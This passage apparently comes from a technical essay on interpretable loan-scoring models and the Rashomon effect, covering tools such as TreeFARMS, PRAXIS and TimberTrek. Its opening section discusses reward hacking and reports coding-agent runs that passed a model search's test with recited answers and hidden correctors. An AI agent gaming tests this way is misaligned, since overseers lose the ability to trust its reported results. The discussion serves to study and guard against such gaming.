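A lender's most convincing reply is to use a readable model. If the model it deploys is the four-leaf tree that its officers read, the model has no hidden stage and needs no separate reporter. A search could still find a tree with a confusing input, such as a mixture of thirty columns, but officers would at least see that they don't understand it. Christiano and colleagues agree that people could avoid the vault problem by not using systems that search for incomprehensible plans, but they worry that such systems may work so well that someone will build them anyway. That worry is serious for systems that plan complex actions, but much less so for credit scoring, where a readable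 model is often nearly as accurate.

Another reply is that a weak search exploits a faulty measure less. In the earlier example with readable and opaque candidates, a search over ten models, five of each kind, returns a readable one about 59% of the time, while a search over 1,000 almost never does. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-$n$ would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about advanced AI systems that pursue a fixed objective. Under the conditions it sets out, highly competent pursuit of the objective is unsafe, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results.

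But the number of candidates is a poor guide to the strength of a search. The Agentic-imodels runs that produced recited answers tried few candidates by the standards of random search. An agent that can read the test questions doesn't need thousands of attempts to find a trick. Gao and colleagues similarly warn against comparing optimisation methods by KL divergence, because reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same gain. A lender that limits its coding agent to 50 rounds may therefore get less protection than it expects.

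Held-out tests catch the crudest tricks, such as the recited answers, but they missed the hidden correctors. A human simulator would also pass any held-out test that people can mark correctly. A held-out test is therefore most useful when it differs in kind from the search's test, for example by using real applicants instead of artificial data, or officers instead of a language model.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) suggests a standard for such a test. It defines reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, the behaviour under which the proxy and the true goal were known to be correlated. In its driving example, higher average speed normally means shorter commutes, so a system that maximises speed is reward hacking if it does worse on the true goal than typical human drivers. For the lender, the base policy is its old scorecard, so the search has failed if officers explain refusals less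 well with the new model than they did with the scorecard, however high the new model's score.

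## Choosing among many equally accurate models

A lender can avoid hidden stages by deploying a model that its officers can read in full, if that model is accurate enough. A search normally returns only one model, but on many datasets thousands of others are practically as accurate, and some of them may be much easier to explain.

The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which four characters describe the same crimes in entirely different ways. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose loss is within a stated margin of the best. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

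$$R_\theta = \{f \in F \mid L(f) - L_{\min} \leq \theta\}$$

where $F$ is the class of models, $L(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ on the training data, $L_{\min}$ is the lowest such loss in the class and $\theta$ is the margin. If the best decision tree is wrong for 15% of applicants and $\theta = 0.01$, the set contains every tree that is wrong for at most 16%. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) distinguishes a set defined over the whole population from one defined on validation data. A lender can compute only the second, so sampling error affects which models belong to it.

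### When a simple model can be as accurate

Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue that a large Rashomon set makes it more likely that a simple model is among the accurate ones. They measure the set's size by the Rashomon ratio, the share of models in the class that belong to the set. In their most basic example, the simple models are a random sample from a class of 100,000. If 1% of the class is in the set, 526 simple models are enough for a 99% chance that the best of them is nearly as accurate as the best model in the class. If 0.1% is in the set, it takes 5,156 simple models.

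They acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample, so they also give a more realistic version with two conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model within some distance $\delta$, and the loss must be smooth, meaning it changes by at most $K\delta$ over that distance. The simple neighbour of the best model then has a loss of at most $L_{\min} + K\delta$, so it belongs to the set whenever $K\delta \leq \theta$. A larger set has room for more good models that lie far apart, each with its own simple neighbour.

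For example, the first condition fails if the data follow the earlier policy of approving applicants who meet exactly one of two criteria. A search restricted to scorecards would then lose accuracy.

To test the idea, Semenova and colleagues ran five standard methods, from logistic regression to gradient boosting, on 38 public datasets. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees of depth seven, with a margin of five percentage points. On the datasets with the largest ratios, the five methods had training accuracies within about five points of each other, and all of them did about as well on new data. But even these ratios were only around $10^{-37}$ percent, compared with $10^{-40}$ percent or less for the small ones. At that size, the random-sample argument would require more than $10^{39}$ simple models, so the results must depend on how well simple models approximate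 complex ones. A lender might also be unwilling to give up five points of accuracy for a simpler model.

The methods sometimes performed equally well even when the ratio was small, possibly because highly correlated features make the ratio look smaller than it should. Similar results from several methods are therefore only weak evidence that the set is large, but they are easy to check for. If logistic regression does as well as gradient boosting, the lender may not need the theory, because it already has a fairly simple model.

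Data about people often have large Rashomon ratios, and Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace this to randomness in the outcomes. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on illnesses and job losses that no application form can predict. Suppose such events flip the outcome for a share $\rho$ of applicants. A model with error $e$ then has an expected error of

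$$e(1-\rho) + (1-e)\rho = \rho + (1-2\rho)\,e$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, errors of 0.10 and 0.15 become 0.26 and 0.29. The gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.03, so with a margin of 0.04 the second model would now be in the set.

Their own explanation also involves the analyst, who switches to a simpler class of models when noise makes complex ones do worse on validation data than on training data. A larger share of the models in the simpler class is good. When they added noise to four datasets, cross-validation did choose shallower trees.

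*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) concludes that the Rashomon effect suppresses the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. That is plausible for noisy tabular data such as loan records, and it fits the small gaps that Freitas found between readable and opaque models. But it doesn't hold in every case. Constraints reduced accuracy by 13 percentage points in Kumar's earthquake models, and Semenova and colleagues warn that their method of estimating the ratio may not suit images.

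### Listing every good tree

For some model classes, software can list the whole set of equally accurate models without using the theory. This is difficult because there are so many candidates. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ decision trees of depth four for 20 yes-or-no features.

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, present TreeFARMS, the first program to produce a complete list for trees with few leaves. It scores a tree $t$ with $H_t$ leaves by

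$$\mathrm{Obj}(t) = \text{share of cases wrong} + \lambda H_t$$

and lists every tree whose score is at most $(1+\varepsilon)$ times the lowest possible score. An existing program, GOSDT, first finds the best tree. TreeFARMS then builds trees from the top down and drops a partial tree as soon as it can prove that no way of completing it would qualify.

Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, $\lambda = 0.01$, and the best tree has four leaves and 160 errors, for a score of 0.20. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the limit is 0.21. Now consider a partial tree with three leaves, whose final leaves misclassify 190 applicants. Even if the rest of the tree made no errors, its score would be at least $0.19 + 0.03 = 0.22$, so TreeFARMS discards it and every tree that could be grown from it.

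A second bound uses applicants who are identical on every feature but had different outcomes, because any tree must be wrong about some of them. If the final leaves had only 170 errors, the first bound would be 0.20 and the program would keep the partial tree. But if the unfinished part contains 15 unavoidable errors, the second bound is 0.215 and the program can discard the tree.

TreeFARMS saves memory by storing shared subtrees only once. If any of 1,000 left branches can go with any of 1,000 right branches, it stores 2,000 branches instead of a million trees. On Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, it found about $10^8$ trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a method that samples trees at random found 488 distinct trees, and other common methods, such as random forests, found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these other methods weren't accurate enough to qualify. A lender that reruns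 an ordinary search with different random seeds may therefore see only a tiny part of the set.

The size of the set depends heavily on the settings. For COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, a small penalty per leaf ($\lambda = 0.005$) and a limit of 15% above the best score gave $10^{12}$ trees, too many to store individually.

TreeFARMS is also often impractical for larger datasets. When Heile and colleagues ran it on 24 datasets with trees of depth five, it finished only four within 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory. Their program, PRAXIS, returns only trees that qualify, but it can miss some. For each possible split, it quickly builds a good tree on either side and drops the split if the two trees together exceed the limit. On the 22 datasets where an exact method could supply the full list, PRAXIS found at least 98% of the trees on average. On a credit dataset with 30,000 cases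 and 225 yes-or-no features, it took 26 seconds, while the exact method SORTeD took 18 hours.

Methods that list the full set exactly also exist for rule lists and rule sets, but *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) notes that they scale poorly as the margin or the number of rules grows. For opaque models, researchers usually retrain on resampled data and get only part of the set.

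*CASHomon Sets* (2026), which covers several model classes at once, is the closest match to an automated model search. It considers the models produced by fitting each class with different hyperparameters, and keeps those within the margin. A whole class can drop out if others are more accurate, so a lender could see whether any readable class remains. However, because it includes only one model per hyperparameter setting, it leaves out most of the trees that TreeFARMS would list.

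### Choosing by criteria outside the objective

Once the lender has the list, it can filter by any property, including one nobody thought of before the search. A Pareto front is less useful for this because it contains only the best trade-offs on measures chosen beforehand. It would exclude a tree with one more leaf and slightly more errors than another, even if that were the only tree without a feature that officers find hard to explain.

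*TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for inspecting such lists of decision trees. It shows all the trees as concentric rings. The innermost ring contains the first test of each tree, and a wider segment means more trees use that test. Users can filter the trees by accuracy, depth, features and the smallest number of cases in a leaf, then open several side by side and save the ones they like with a comment.

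In one example, the list contains 1,365 trees that predict reoffending. Removing the trees that use age or sex leaves 33. Removing all those that use prior crimes leaves none, which proves that every tree within the chosen limits needs that feature. An ordinary search that fails to find a suitable model proves much less, since it may have missed one. The proof covers only this data and this kind of tree, but a lender could use the same kind of proof to show whether it could have dropped a feature.

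With a list this long, lucky results are especially likely, so the lender still has to test its chosen tree on fresh applicants.

There is little evidence that people choose better models this way. The examples in *TimberTrek* are hypothetical, and Wang and colleagues did not test the tool with users. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes a similar tool for networks that classify images by comparing parts of them with stored examples. In a user study, people could quickly change which examples a network used without making it less accurate. The study shows that the tool works, but not that people understood the resulting networks better.

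In the most relevant experiment, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (*Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, 2025) trained 92 similarly accurate models of demand for rental bikes, each a sum of curves and a few pairwise terms. The models differed in the features they left out, the number of interactions, the detail of the curves and which curves had to be monotone. For one group of the 108 participants, an algorithm learned from each person's responses which model to show next, while the other group had no personalisation. The algorithm settled on different models for different people, but personalisation had no significant effect on the quality of the insights people drew or on how they rated the models.

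Both groups reported understanding the models well, so there may have been little room for improvement. Participants also saw only readable models with up to five features. Replacing a confusing model with a readable one might therefore still help, but the result gives a lender little reason to offer each officer a different version.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Having many good models makes it easier to find one that officers can read, but harder to learn about borrowers from it. Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 loans and knows whether each borrower had been in the same job for at least two years, and whether they had been at the same address for that long.

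| Two years in job | Two years at address | Borrowers | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 450 | 45 |
| Yes | No | 50 | 25 |
| No | Yes | 50 | 25 |
| No | No | 450 | 270 |

The two features agree for 90% of borrowers. A model that approves everyone with two years in the job is wrong about 70 people who default and 205 who would have repaid, or 27.5% in total. A model that uses only the address has the same error, and using both features doesn't reduce it.

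Both models reject the 450 people in the last row. An officer using the first model tells them that they haven't been in their job long enough, and an officer using the second tells them that they haven't lived at their address long enough. Each officer describes the model correctly. A search limited to one feature has to choose between the two models, perhaps by random seed, and someone who reads the chosen model may conclude that the other feature doesn't matter.

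Perhaps neither feature causes defaults. Unstable earnings might lead people to change jobs, move house and miss payments. If so, an applicant who turned down a better job to complete two years in the old one would get the loan without becoming more likely to repay it.

Either model still meets the lender's original requirement that officers be able to explain refusals. The problem arises when someone uses the model to learn why people default, or when an officer presents the model's reason as a fact about the applicant.

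The choice also affects who gets a loan, because the two models disagree about the 100 people in the middle rows. In general, two models that are each wrong for 15% of applicants can disagree about up to 30% of them, if they are never wrong about the same applicant. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) defines the Rashomon effect as a set of equally plausible accounts with no evidence that favours one of them. An applicant whom one model approves and the other refuses could reasonably call the decision arbitrary, even if the model is easy to read.

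Larger models have the same problem. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes a study of autonomous driving in which models with similar validation performance led to significantly different explanations of the same predictions. In the paper's own experiments, combining several equally good models could work better than using one when conditions changed. A lender that combined fifty trees might get the same benefit, but its officers would have to read fifty trees instead of one.

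### Reporting what the good models share

One response is to report what holds for the whole Rashomon set. Xin and colleagues do this with model class reliance, a method from Fisher and colleagues (2019) that gives the lowest and highest importance a feature has across the set. A common measure of importance is how much a model's error rises after the software shuffles the feature's values among the applicants.

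In the job and address example, four models have the lowest error, 27.5%. The table shows how much each model's error rises after shuffling one feature, or after shuffling both together so that each person gets another person's pair of values.

| Model approves people with | Job | Address | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years in job | 0.225 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Two years at address | 0 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
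| Both | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| At least one | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.21 |

Each feature alone ranges from 0 to 0.225, so a good model can omit either one. The pair ranges only from 0.21 to 0.24, because every good model needs at least one of them. The lender can therefore say that stability in work or housing helps predict repayment, but not which of the two does. Reporting only the separate ranges would make both features look dispensable.

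Xin and colleagues computed separate ranges for real data. In a survey about coupons for bars, two features recording how often people go to bars had by far the highest minimum and maximum importance, so every good tree relied on them. In the reoffending data, features based on prior offences were very important in some trees. These features are different thresholds on the same count, so one can often replace another, like job and address. The filter in *TimberTrek* is more informative here because it shows that every tree on its list uses prior offences in some form.

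The ranges depend on having a nearly complete list, since a single missing tree could set the lowest or highest importance. For sets too large to store, Xin and colleagues estimated the ranges from a random sample, and a quarter of the trees was usually enough. But this requires software that can sample from the whole set, because models from repeated ordinary searches could give much too narrow a range.

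Even an exact range describes a variable's importance for prediction, not its causal effect. If the lender had never recorded addresses, the only good model in the example would use the job, and the range for the job would shrink to a single value, 0.225. The job would then look indispensable, even though the borrowers were the same. To find out whether keeping a job prevents defaults, the lender would need other evidence, such as the repayment records of people who lost their jobs because a factory closed.
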